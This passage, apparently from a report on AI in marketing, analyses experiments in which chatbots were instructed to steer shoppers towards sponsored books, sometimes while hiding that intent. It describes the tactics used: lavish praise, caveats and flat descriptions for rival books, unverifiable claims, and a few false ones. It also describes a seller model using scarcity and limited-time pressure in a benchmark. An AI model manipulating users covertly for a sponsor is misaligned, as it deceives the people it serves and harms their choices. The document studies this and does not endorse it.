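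| Chat, persuasion | The model argued for them | 61.2% | 37.6% | 22.3% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 38.7% | 39.9% |
| Chat, subtle persuasion | The model argued for them while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 38.2% | 14.6% |

People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. For people using search, the 95% confidence interval for this rate was 18.3% to 26.5%, which includes 20%, so placement in search may have had no effect. Moving from search to chat made little difference unless the researchers instructed the model to persuade.

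The 61.2% includes people who would have picked a sponsored book anyway. Suppose the chatbot swayed a share *s* of participants, all of whom took a sponsored book, and the rest chose at random:

s + 0.20 × (1 − s) = 0.612

This gives an *s* of about 51%, so the chatbot would have changed the choice of roughly half the participants. For subtle persuasion, the same calculation gives 26%.

Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, but only about 80 people used each model in each condition. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate under ordinary persuasion (47.6%) and one of the highest with labels (60.0%), which suggests that chance strongly influenced these figures. Even 47.6% is more than double the random rate, so a general-purpose model can steer shoppers when instructed to.

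### Steering a choice and creating a sale

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a $1 bonus instead. The researchers had predicted that more people would keep their book after using a chatbot than after using search. The share who kept it ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across conditions, and no two conditions differed statistically significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

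The chatbot therefore changed which book people chose, without clear evidence that they valued it more. To see what this means for sales, treat keeping the book as a purchase, and assume that people were equally likely to keep sponsored and other books. Out of 1,000 people in each condition, the results would be:

| | Keep a sponsored book | Keep another book | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | 74 | 257 | 331 |
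| Chat, persuasion | 230 | 146 | 376 |

The sponsors gain 156 sales, but 111 of them come at the expense of other books. The remaining 45 are the increase in total sales, which could be due to chance. A publisher that pays for promotion would still be pleased, because it doesn't care where its extra sales come from. The shop gains from steering only if it charges for the promotion or earns more on the sponsored books. If every publisher paid for the same promotion, much of the advantage would cancel out.

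Persuasion could still affect total sales despite the null result. The difference between persuasion and search was 4.6 percentage points, with an ordinary 95% interval from about −2 to +11. Participants in all three persuasion groups also kept their books more often than those in either placement group. Pooling the persuasion groups and comparing them with the pooled placement groups gives a difference of about 6.5 points, with an interval from roughly 2 to 11. This comparison was not planned, and two of the persuasion groups came from the second experiment, so it is only weak evidence that persuasion may create some sales.

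Salvi and colleagues argue that the models created genuine conviction, because people who had been steered kept their books at least as often as everyone else. But about 62% of the people in the main persuasion group preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the bonus was $2. Most participants in every group seem to have had little attachment to their choice.

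The survey answers fit this interpretation. People rated the persuasive chatbot higher than the search page (4.16 against 3.85 out of 5), but they were no more confident that their book suited them.

### Few people noticed, and labels helped only a little

Only 22.3% of people in the main persuasion group said they had noticed any bias. Some may have been guessing, since about 11% of people in the two placement groups said the same and were not clearly better than chance at picking out the sponsored books. But those who reported bias in the main persuasion group were more accurate, and on average 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

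When the model had instructions to be subtle, 14.6% reported bias, not reliably more than with placement alone. The model was also less persuasive under these instructions, because it had to give up some of its most noticeable methods.

The labels and warning reduced the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, from 61.2% to 55.5%. The interval runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1, so disclosure may have had no effect or may have removed nearly a third of the chatbot's effect above chance. The labelled group also took part two weeks after the unlabelled one, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups at the same time.

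Even with labels and a warning, 60% of participants said they had noticed no bias. Some may have missed the labels, and others may not have considered an openly sponsored recommendation biased. A label on a display ad, including one that says AI made the picture, marks something separate that people can skip. In this chat, the label appeared next to the sponsored book, but the persuasion was in the model's advice about all five books.

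The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them reconsider their choice between the book and $1. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each persuasion group, compared with 3.2 points for chat placement and 1.2 for search. In the main persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book switched to the cash, and five switched the other way. That left 32.4% keeping their book, almost the same as the 31.8% in the search group. Any extra value people had placed on the recommended books largely disappeared once they knew about the promotion.

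### Praise for one book and faint praise for the rest

Salvi and colleagues identified 11 persuasive strategies in the chats, six that promote a book and five that make it less appealing. They then used three newer AI models to check all 1,207 persuasion chats for these strategies, and counted a strategy as present only when all three models detected it.

In the main persuasion group, the chatbot used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books. It was also 65 points more likely to connect sponsored books to the reader's tastes and 43 points more likely to make claims about their reception that nobody could check against the catalogue. False claims, such as an inflated rating, were only 3 points more common.

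The chatbot also made unsponsored books sound less appealing. It added caveats or warnings to them 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored books, and it was 42 points more likely to describe them flatly, with no reason to be interested. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. A reader who asked for a thriller might get an enthusiastic paragraph about a sponsored book and read that another was well written but slow.

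Talking down the non-sponsored books was more closely linked to people's choices than praising the sponsored ones. In the researchers' statistical model, a chat that added caveats to every non-sponsored book and to no sponsored book was 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than one that treated both groups equally. The corresponding figure was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for personalisation. Enthusiastic praise had no clear link with choices, probably because nearly every sponsored book received it, which left little to compare.

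As with Javo's selling behaviours, these links do not show that the caveats changed people's minds. A reader with vague tastes may have given the model more room to steer and also been easier to persuade. An experiment could settle this by telling some models, chosen at random, to avoid caveats.

### How far the result applies to real shops

Nobody in the experiments spent their own money. A person who would rather have a dollar than the book has little reason to resist a recommendation, whereas someone buying a $900 sofa would probably compare several and read reviews elsewhere. The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books online, so they had no independent way to check what the chatbot said. (The researchers were later unable to deliver the e-books and paid people the retail price instead, but no one knew that during the experiments.)

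The search placement tested was also a weak form of advertising. The software moved random books to the top of the page without changing their descriptions. In real paid search, advertisers choose which searches to bid on, write text meant to sell, and compete in an auction that favours relevant ads. The main result, that the chatbot nearly tripled the rate of sponsored choices, therefore compares strong persuasion with search placement that had little effect.

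The comparison between the two chat groups is fairer because both used the same interface. It suggests that instructions to persuade raised sponsored choices from 26.8% to 61.2%, but not that a conversation was necessary. The experiments did not test a web page with a glowing description of one book and dull descriptions of the other four, which might have worked nearly as well.

In other ways, the design may understate what a real advertiser could do. The sponsored book was a random one of the five the software retrieved, while a real advertiser would try to promote books to the readers most likely to want them. But shoppers who return to the same chatbot may learn to distrust it, and few shops would want an assistant that disparages four of the five books it retrieves.

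### The ads that ChatGPT shows

The ads that OpenAI began testing in the United States on 9 February 2026 are closer to paid placement than to persuasion. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the ads are labelled "sponsored", appear separately from the answer and do not influence it. If OpenAI keeps to this rule, ChatGPT cannot praise an advertiser's product or add caveats to a rival's in return for payment. The 61.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how these ads perform.

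A language model still helps choose the ads. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), the model interprets what the user wants from several turns of the conversation, and an auction then selects the ad. By August the ads had reached the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil and several other countries.

Most published results concern clicks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Similarweb Data* (2026) gives an overall click-through rate of 0.68% in May, about twice the 0.35% that the research company Similarweb quotes for display ads. *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S.* (Southern, 2026) reports that by September the rate was above 1% in four countries but still below 1% in the United States.

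Search ads get far more clicks than ads in ChatGPT. Campaign Asia's *‘Still finding its feet’* reports that one early advertiser had a click-through rate of 0.91% in ChatGPT, against a benchmark of 6.4% for Google search in the same industry. But the two kinds of ad often reach people at different moments. Similarweb found that 83% of the queries that triggered ChatGPT ads would not have triggered a Google Shopping ad, according to PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don’t Exist in Traditional Search*. For example, someone asking how to make a dark room more pleasant may not yet have thought of buying a lamp.

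Clicks can also be expensive. *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) puts the cost at $3 to $22 per click, depending on the advertiser. If the lamp shop paid $3 per click and 3% of visitors bought a lamp, each sale would cost $100 in advertising, twice the price of the lamp. At $22 per click, each sale would cost over $700.

### Do the ads lead to sales?

The evidence on sales is mixed. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* that, in the United States, visits from ChatGPT ads brought in only a fraction of the revenue per visit from paid search, and most advertisers recorded no sales from them. Low visit numbers may partly explain why so many advertisers had no sales. If each advertiser received 50 visits and 1% of visitors bought something, about 60% of advertisers would have no sales by chance alone.

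Unpaid links from ChatGPT have also performed modestly. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* compares more than 50,000 purchases that followed such links with 164 million from other channels, across 973 shopping sites. According to the summary in PPC Land's *ChatGPT holds two thirds market share as Gemini and Grok gain ground*, visitors from ChatGPT were less valuable than those from every major channel except paid social media. This evidence is only indirect, because people who follow a link in an answer may behave differently from those who click on an ad.

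Some advertisers report better results. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per new customer through ChatGPT ads than its average for paid search. But this figure counts all customers credited to the ads, including any who would have signed up without them. OpenAI's own reports have the same limitation because they count conversions after someone clicks on or sees an ad, according to its *Measure results*.

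OpenAI's *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline* describes a software company's two-month test, in which more than 70% of clicks on its ChatGPT ads became website sessions. The company compared ChatGPT with other channels at similar spending but did not randomly assign people to them. The 70% figure also doesn't show how many sessions led to sales.

ChatGPT ads may be no worse value than search ads, even with lower revenue per visit. Suppose 100 visitors from search buy three lamps, two of which they would have bought without the ad, while 100 visitors from ChatGPT buy one lamp that they would not otherwise have bought. Search has three times the revenue per visit, but each channel has produced one extra sale. Reaching people earlier could make ChatGPT ads more useful than their sales figures suggest, but it could also mean most visitors are not ready to buy.

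Of these results, the closest to an answer is the one for Dose, a supplement and wellness brand. WorkMagic, a measurement company, found that the ads produced a statistically significant increase in purchases from Dose, and that 67% of the extra purchases came from new customers. But a statistically significant increase can still be too small to cover the cost of the ads, and one brand in an OpenAI announcement may not be typical.

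Advertisers are spending heavily despite the limited evidence. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that OpenAI's advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, days after agencies complained publicly about poor results. Some of that spending is probably experimental. OpenAI also encourages companies to try the ads by offering new advertisers a $500 credit when they spend $500 (*Advertise in ChatGPT*).

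Advertisers can't check the conversations in which their ads appeared, because OpenAI keeps those private. An analyst quoted by Digiday argues that this makes outside measurement essential. OpenAI is exploring regional experiments with the measurement companies Haus, WorkMagic and Measured. Haus has run similar tests of Meta's ads.

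## Selling where customers respond late or rarely

A company that advertises in ChatGPT can count its clicks the same day. But if it sells $40,000 software contracts, it may wait half a year to find out whether any of those clicks led to a sale, and it may have only a handful of sales to learn from. A language model can write as many versions of a message as the company wants, but the company still needs a way to tell which ones work.

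### The feedback loop

Companies improve messages from customers' responses in a loop:

1. A model or a person writes several versions of a message.
2. The company shows each version to a different group of customers, chosen at random.
3. It records how each group responds.
4. It keeps the better versions, or trains the model to write more like them, and starts again.

With enough rounds of feedback, the messages should move towards whatever customers respond to, even if nobody understands why they respond. Meta had plenty of data for this when it trained AdLlama. Jiang and colleagues point out that thousands of people in effect rate each ad by clicking on it or ignoring it. But this process can only select from the versions someone has written, and it improves the response the company records, which may not be the response the company cares about.

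Late responses limit how many rounds of testing a company can run. A shop that knows its results after three days could run about 120 rounds a year, while a company whose customers take six months to decide can run only two. When responses are rare or vary a lot by chance, the company will often keep the wrong version. The market can also change before the company has found the right one. Such a change may be why the outdoor company's AI images on Instagram had lost most of their lead eighteen months later.

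### How many people a test needs

A common rule of thumb gives the size of test needed to compare two response rates:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

- n is the number of people, or views, that each version needs.
- p is the average of the two response rates, written as a fraction.
- d is the difference between the rates that the company wants to be able to detect.

If the true difference is d, a test of this size has about an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The 16 follows from a formula used by Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*:

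t = √(n ÷ 2) × (difference ÷ standard deviation)

A result is significant at the usual level when t is above 1.96, which happens 80% of the time if the expected t is 2.8. Solving for n, the number of customers in each group, gives about 16 (2 × 2.8²) times the variance (the standard deviation squared), divided by the square of the difference between the group averages. For a yes-or-no response, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the response rate.

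Suppose an advertiser wants to detect a rise in click-through rate from 3.1% to 3.3%, roughly what AdLlama achieved. The average rate p is then 0.032 and the difference d is 0.002, so each version needs about 124,000 views, which is manageable for a large advertiser on Facebook.

Suppose a sales team emails people at companies that have never heard of it, and 0.1% of them eventually sign a contract. AdLlama's relative gain of 6.7% would be a difference of 0.0067 percentage points, and detecting it would take about 3.6 million prospects per version. A team that contacts 2,000 people a week and tests two versions would need about 68 years, and would probably run out of suitable companies before then.

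Instead of waiting for statistical significance, the team could keep whichever version is ahead after a year, when each will have reached about 52,000 people and won about 52 contracts. If one version really is 6.7% better, it will be ahead a little over 60% of the time. This is better than tossing a coin, but many of the winning messages would have won by luck, and a model trained on them would also learn from those lucky results.

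A significant result from such a small test would also be misleading. After a year, only a gap of about 38% or more would be significant, so a true gain of 6.7% would have to appear nearly six times as large as it is to reach significance. A case study that reports 40% more contracts from a few thousand emails is suspect for the same reason.

### The noise in advertising returns

Much larger advertisers have the same trouble. Lewis and Rao analysed 25 experiments, mostly by big American retailers, with ads costing $2.8 million in total. In a typical experiment, the ads cost $0.14 per person. If the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, the ads must raise sales by $0.35 per person to earn a 25% return. But sales averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot.

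An experiment with 2 million people could usually distinguish that 25% return from ads that had no effect. With 200,000 people, it would miss the effect 74% of the time. Distinguishing a 15% return from a 5% loss would take about 29 million people in each group, by the same rule of thumb, because the difference is less than 6 cents in sales per person.

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports that the median confidence interval for the return on advertising in its experiments was more than 100 percentage points wide. A campaign that seemed to break even could plausibly have lost half its money or earned 50%. These experiments compared an ad with no ad, and the difference between two wordings of the same ad will usually be even smaller.

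Ordinary sales records are much more plentiful than experiments, but they can be badly biased. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent per view and earns $30 in profit for each extra sale, so it breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the people who see the ad were already 0.1 percentage points more likely to buy than people who don't see it, that difference would be six times as large as the effect the ad needs to break even.

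eBay's search ads show how much money can depend on this. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), Blake, Nosko and Tadelis switched off eBay's ads for searches that included its own name, and nearly all the lost visitors arrived through unpaid links instead. Ads for other searches brought in some new and occasional customers, but most of the spending went on regular customers who would have bought anyway, and the average return was negative. A model trained on the sales credited to those ads would have had millions of examples and learned to advertise to eBay's most loyal users.

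### Choosing by a proxy

A company with few sales can judge its messages by something more common, such as clicks or replies. How well this works depends on r, the correlation across versions between the proxy and the real goal. It is 1 if the two always rise and fall together in proportion, and 0 if they are unrelated. If both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), choosing the best of ten versions by the proxy improves the real goal by an average of:

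gain = 1.54 × r × s

Here, s is the standard deviation of the versions' true performance. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is where the 1.54 comes from. The gain is 1.39 standard deviations when r is 0.9 but 0.31 when r is 0.2.

Language models make extra versions very cheap to produce, but extra versions do little to make up for a poor proxy. If the proxy's correlation with the real outcome (r) is 0.2, choosing the best of 100 versions gains about 0.50 standard deviations. A company would gain about as much by choosing the better of two versions with r at 0.9.

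Clicks can be a poor proxy for sales. *How Search Engine Advertising Affects Sales over Time* (2020) found that click-through rate only weakly predicted sales from search ads, and the relationship became negative late in the campaign. Companies with enough purchase data have done better by using it instead of clicks. In *Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025), Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger compared training the product recommendation software at the Swiss retailer Digitec Galaxus on clicks and on orders. Training on orders raised the value of goods sold more than five times as much as training on clicks did.

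*Conversion-Based Dynamic-Creative-Optimization in Native Advertising* (2022) describes a similar change in software that chooses between combinations of ad elements. Choosing by conversions instead of clicks lowered the click-through rate by only 0.9% and cut the advertisers' cost per conversion by at least 30%. Neither system used a language model to write anything, but a system that did would face the same choice of what to learn from.

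The sales team with 0.1% conversion can't copy them, because the best proxies tend to be the slowest and noisiest. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found that measures that were more sensitive in the short term tracked the long-term goal less well. A measure that tracks the goal closely is likely to share the goal's noise.

When contracts are this rare, choosing a version by a mediocre proxy can even work better than choosing it by contracts. Suppose the team sends ten versions to 10,000 people each, which takes about a year, and the versions' true contract rates vary with a standard deviation of 6.7% of the average. Each version wins about ten contracts, so few that the correlation between the observed and true contract rates is only about 0.21. Choosing the version with the most contracts then raises the expected contract rate by about 2%.

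Now suppose 4% of people reply, and reply rates vary between versions by the same percentage as contract rates. The team can measure reply rates much more accurately. If the true reply rate has a correlation of 0.5 with the true contract rate, choosing a version by its replies raises the contract rate by about 4%. Choosing by replies works better than choosing by contracts as long as that correlation is above roughly 0.26.

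The team can't easily find out whether it is, because it doesn't have the contract data. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) gives a method for combining several quick measures into one that best predicts long-term results, but the method needs a history of A/B tests for which the company has both the quick measures and the long-term results.

### Deciding before the results are in

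Sometimes the sales will come, but not before the company has to choose. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives the example of a retailer that enrols customers in an email experiment over four weeks and counts purchases within two weeks of each email. While enrolment continues, the share of enrolled customers whose two weeks are over is:

share complete = (t − w) ÷ t

where t is the time since the start and w is the waiting time, both in weeks. After 2.8 weeks, the share is two sevenths. For the business sales team, with a wait of 26 weeks, it would be 13% after 30 weeks. The team would have contacted 60,000 people and know the outcome for 8,000 of them, which at a rate of 0.1% means eight contracts, or about four per version.

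One solution is a surrogate index, which predicts the late outcome from early signals such as website visits, using data from customers whose outcomes are already known. In Chen's simulations, an estimate made after two and a half weeks was as precise as one made after six weeks, when all the purchases were in.

This works only if the early signals capture the message's whole effect on sales. An email might persuade people to buy in a shop next week without making them visit the website, and the index would miss those sales. In the simulations, the index's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 68% of the time when a fifth of the effect bypassed the early signals, and never contained it when three fifths did.

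A company may not notice the problem. Chen also tested the index on a real email experiment with 64,000 customers, hiding most of the purchases and comparing the estimates with the full data. The index was off by about 25%, but a statistical check for such errors raised a warning in only 11% of trials. Chen recommends a more cautious method that uses the known outcomes to correct the predictions. This method was reliable in the retailer example but saved only about half a week.

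Even the cautious method failed when the effect of the message changed during the experiment. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 57% of the time, because the only known outcomes came from the earliest customers. A sales team that waits six months for results always faces this risk, since it has to decide what to send in July from the reactions of people it wrote to in January.

### Early results that reverse

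Many companies have had more reassuring experience with short tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely proves harmful later. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months.

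The exceptions are relevant to marketing. Facebook removed some of its quality controls for a random group of users, and the controls against clickbait and pages full of ads mattered most. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A model rewarded for one month's clicks would have got this wrong, and so would any company that tested for only a month.

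Google found something similar with its own search ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a way to measure how ads change people's habits. Two groups see different selections of ads for several months. Both groups then see the same ads, and if one still clicks less, it must have learned to ignore ads during the earlier period.

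People who had seen worse ads became less willing to click on any ad. Google used these results to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reports that this was good for both its business and its users. But each study took about three months, so Google had only a few results to build its predictions on, which Hohnhold and colleagues call "extremely small data at Google".

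The platforms in the workshop mostly measure things that people do often, such as watching or clicking. The participants warned that the usual shortcut, using a measure's early value in place of its long-term value, can work poorly for rare, one-off purchases such as travel bookings. Business contracts are even less frequent than these purchases. Sigerson and colleagues note that few platforms have run enough long experiments to learn which early measures are good substitutes for long-term ones. A company with one sales team therefore has little chance of learning this alone.

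### Tests whose versions reach different people

Even a model trained on plentiful, fast responses can learn the wrong lesson if each version of an ad reaches a different audience. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram, most of them for jobs with the City of Detroit. The city also wanted to use the results in posters and flyers. Facebook assigned people to the ads at random, but its software then chose which of those people saw them. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for ads showing a domestic violence officer and 47.4% for ads showing a patrol officer.

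Those differences are small, but gender is one of the few traits that advertisers can see. The audiences could differ more in interests or buying habits that advertisers can't see, and those differences could reverse a result. Suppose ad A gets clicks from 4% of keen gardeners and 1% of other people, while ad B gets 3.5% and 0.8%. Ad A does better with both groups. But if gardeners make up 30% of A's audience and 70% of B's, A's overall click rate is 1.9% and B's is 2.7%. A model trained on that result would learn to write more ads like B.

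Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, checked how often the ads in an A/B test reach different kinds of people. Four of the five researchers work for Meta. In 181,890 A/B tests, 22% of the comparisons of audience traits differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. In tests that compared an ad with no ad, the figure was 0.16%, because the same selection applies to both groups.

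Meta's advertisers can reduce the problem by giving both versions the same settings, including the budget, the target audience and where the ads appear. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests set up this way. But only three of the 181,890 tests met all the conditions, and a search of two years of records added 17 more. Email avoids the problem because the sender decides who gets which version.

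### Can general knowledge replace responses?

One view is that a model without customer responses will write the kind of text that was common in its training data and that human raters preferred, which may be competent but generic. ChatGPT's marketing-style subject lines at Nextdoor fit this description.

The opposing view is that people's reasons for buying are similar from one shop to the next, and that models are trained on a great deal of text about them. In the Upworthy tests, models not trained on the results picked the catchier of two headlines up to 65% of the time. Javo raised sales on websites whose conversations were not in its training data, and general-purpose chatbots steered book buyers towards sponsored titles without data on earlier customers.

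Written advice about persuasion also seems to contain useful information. *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles* scored pairs of ads by how closely they followed a list of such principles. It measured effectiveness by how well people remembered each ad the next day, which is only a proxy for sales. The ad with the higher score was more effective in 75% of pairs, while expert judgement identified the more effective ad in 55% and conventional advance testing in 59%.

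Human marketers don't set a high standard either. Hartnett, Kennedy and colleagues (2016), in *Marketers' intuitions about the sales effectiveness of advertisements*, asked marketers around the world which television ads had sold more, and they did no better than chance. Hartnett and Kennedy's (2017) summary, *How's Your Judgement?*, reports that 51% of about 2,200 predictions were correct. The predictions came from 700 people at one global consumer goods company and its agencies, and years in the job made no difference.

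Some people did somewhat better, including those who knew the product category. A column in MediaCat reports a figure of 61% for consumer research staff. It suggests that the others had learned so little because marketers make some decisions too quickly to think about the results, and other decisions too rarely to see a pattern.

Competition doesn't necessarily correct advertisers' mistakes. Lewis and Rao found that similar companies in the same industry spent vastly different amounts on advertising, which they attribute partly to the lack of reliable evidence about what it earns. A model may therefore match a typical marketing department without learning what customers respond to. The 51% and the 65% aren't comparable, because predicting the sales from a television ad is probably harder than predicting clicks on a headline.

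In the Upworthy results, models trained on past tests were also right far more often than those relying on general knowledge. Lacking such data probably hurts a company more if its customers are unusual. A model's general training data reflects that people like to save money, but it may not include the fact that hospital buyers in one region set their budgets in April, or that a competitor's product failed there last year.

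Salespeople can often learn from a single conversation why a prospect won't buy. A prospect who replies "we're tied to our supplier until June" has given a reason, while an unanswered email is recorded only as a lack of response. Giving the model notes from sales calls may therefore help more than training it on a few dozen contracts, though this is a guess that a company would have to test.

### Does AI marketing text become more alike?

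If models without feedback write generic text, companies that use the same few models may sound alike. Chen and Chan found that ads were less varied when they began as a model's draft.

A model can become generic by copying typical text. Feedback doesn't automatically solve this, because the model can then become repetitive by copying whatever won last time. This happened with the Upworthy headlines, where "shocking" spread, and with the ads at Baidu.

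These experiments compare sets of texts produced at about the same time, so they don't show that marketing as a whole is becoming more uniform. Testing that would require samples of many companies' messages over a long period.

Similar versions also make it harder to learn from customers. If a model's versions differ half as much in how well they sell, choosing the best one gains half as much, and a company needs four times as many people to detect the difference between two of them. A team that gets ten emails from a model, all polite variations on one idea, would learn more by comparing very different approaches, such as an offer to cut costs and a warning about a new regulation.

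### Outreach to businesses

Outbound business-to-business selling, in which a company contacts other businesses that haven't asked to hear from it, has most of these problems. The table shows how long the team that contacts 2,000 people a week would need to compare two versions at different stages of a sale. The rates are assumptions, and the times exclude the wait for the last prospects to decide.

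| Outcome | Assumed average rate | Time to detect a 6.7% difference | Time to detect a 50% difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 4% | 1.6 years | 1.5 weeks |
| Meeting | 1% | 6.8 years | 6 weeks |
| Signed contract | 0.1% | 68 years | 1.2 years |

The team can therefore learn quickly about large differences in replies, and possibly in meetings. But it can easily get more replies without increasing sales. A vague subject line such as "Question about your invoice" might get many answers from people who think they owe money. Some replies are also requests to be left alone, so the team should at least count only replies that express interest.

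The published trials offer little to replace these assumed rates. The trials of AdLlama, Javo and the online retailer's chatbot didn't involve cold emails to businesses, so they can't show whether AI or human outreach gets more replies, meetings or contracts. Stream, the software company that tested ads in ChatGPT, was looking for business customers, but its published result doesn't go beyond website visits. None of this evidence includes deal data for AI or human outreach in 2025 or 2026.

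A useful trial would randomly assign companies, rather than individual people, to receive AI-written or human-written messages, because colleagues may forward emails to each other or decide together. The same salespeople would handle replies to both kinds of message, without knowing which kind the customer had received, so that a better salesperson couldn't make one kind look more effective. After the time a sale usually takes, the researchers would count the contracts and add up their value.

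Under the table's assumptions, detecting even a 50% difference in contracts would take about 64,000 prospects per group, and more if several of them work at the same company. Few sales teams could run such a trial alone, but a firm that sends outreach for many clients could combine their results. With 100 clients of this size, it could collect enough prospects in about eight months to detect a 6.7% difference, provided that the same change in wording helps different kinds of businesses equally.

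## Simulated customers in place of real ones

A sales team that wins one contract per thousand emails could ask a language model to play the buyer. The simulated customer answers within seconds, and the team can consult it thousands of times. The team could use the answers to compare messages before sending them to real customers, or to train a model to sell. Both uses depend on how closely the simulated reactions match real ones.

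### Benchmarks in which a model plays the buyer

SalesLLM, a benchmark that Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Sell More, Play Less*, contains 1,805 sales scenarios, 1,000 in Chinese and 805 in English. The model under test receives a product sheet and tries to sell the product, which may be a household item or a financial service. A second model plays a customer with an age, a job, a city and a level of resistance that ranges from cooperative to adversarial. They talk for up to 20 rounds, and software then scores the conversation:

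score = 0.5 × buying intent + 0.5 × selling skill

A small classifier sorts the customer's final attitude into five classes, from insulting (2 points) to clearly ready to buy (10). It was trained on 19,178 real marketing conversations that experts had labelled. Another language model rates selling skill from 0 to 10, checking whether the customer committed to buying, agreed to a specific next step, revealed their needs and dropped their objections.

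The scores correlate at 0.86 with ratings by eight people who read 2,000 of the conversations, so the software scores transcripts much as people do. But the customers in those conversations were simulated, so this agreement doesn't show that a real customer would have bought anything.

When GPT-4o played the customer in Chinese, human sellers scored 6.33. Five of the 15 models scored higher, led by DeepSeek-Chat and GLM-4.6 at 6.74. Su and colleagues describe the human sellers, who had at least a year's experience, as junior to intermediate.

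General-purpose models don't imitate customers well because their developers trained them to be helpful. When playing a customer, GPT-4o took on the seller's role in 17.4% of its turns, for example by promoting the product it was supposed to be considering. Su and colleagues therefore trained their own simulated customer, CustomerLM, on more than 8,000 sales conversations, which reduced the rate to 8.8%.

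Changing the customer also changed which sellers scored highest. GLM-4-9B, a small model, scored 6.01 in Chinese with GPT-4o as the customer, below the human sellers, but came first, with 7.14, when CustomerLM was the customer. Across the 15 models, scores with the two customers correlated at 0.57 in Chinese and only 0.24 in English. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the English figure runs from about −0.3 to +0.7. The English scores are also close together and come from a single run, so chance probably explains some of the reordering. Still, a company choosing a model from one of these English rankings would have little reason to expect it to rank similarly in the other.

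The simulated customers also differ in how they react to pressure. In one test, the seller could approach a customer again after a refusal. When a customer asked for time to think, one model playing the seller offered a limited-time discount, mentioned other buyers and warned of scarcity. As the customer, CustomerLM went from politely putting off the decision to refusing outright, while GPT-4o tended to stay polite. A company that tested its seller only on GPT-4o could conclude that pressure doesn't put customers off.

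Su and colleagues gave each simulated customer a starting probability of buying. It averaged 0.33 in conversations that ended in a sale and 0.31 in the rest. They take this as evidence that the score does not merely repeat the instructions. The small difference also suggests that customers' initial interest hardly affected whether they bought, whereas real shoppers who arrive wanting a product are much more likely to buy it.

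### Resistant buyers with a built-in weakness

*SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) made resistance the main feature of its simulated customers. The researchers, who work at Samsung, wrote 12 characters for conversations about the company's phones, including an Apple loyalist, a business owner and a privacy sceptic. They ran 13,680 conversations with four small models and no human sellers. In the main experiment, the share of conversations ending in a sale ranged from 24% with Llama 3.1-8B to 73% with Phi-3.5-mini.

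The four models seem to have played both seller and buyer, so a high sales rate could mean that the seller was persuasive or that the buyer was easy to persuade. Teja and colleagues suspected that Phi-3.5-mini's buyers were easy to persuade, and used Llama for their controlled comparisons. With Llama, cutting the limit from 10 turns to five reduced the sales rate from 24.2% to 10.1%, while raising it to 20 made little difference (22.9%).

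The Apple loyalist was among the easiest customers to win over. With most of the sales characters, it bought a Samsung phone in about half of the conversations, while the business owner bought in only 17% to 22%. Real Apple loyalists would probably be among the hardest people to sell a Samsung phone to. But the researchers had specified what would change each character's mind, and for the Apple loyalist it was evidence that the phone had the same features as an iPhone, which a seller can easily provide by listing features. The result therefore reflects how the researchers wrote the character more than how Apple's customers behave.

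The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of customer turns that slipped into the seller's role for Llama, with 1.15% in one table and 7.03% in another.

### Does Javo's benchmark score predict its sales?

Tannenbaum ran Javo, the sales agent tested on 100 websites, on the English half of SalesLLM. The last column shows the percentage of tasks passed on τ-bench, which tests whether a model follows a shop's policies and completes account tasks.

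| Seller | Score with CustomerLM | Score with GPT-4o as customer | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javo | 7.01 | 7.15 | 73% |
| Javo before any sales training | 5.73 | 5.88 | 65% |
| Javo trained only by imitation | 6.51 | 6.65 | 70% |
| Javo without training on shops' rules | 7.13 | 7.25 | 58% |
| Best general-purpose model | 6.21 | 6.37 | 73% |
| People with 1–3 years' experience | 6.13 | – | – |
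| People with 5 or more years' experience | 6.88 | – | – |

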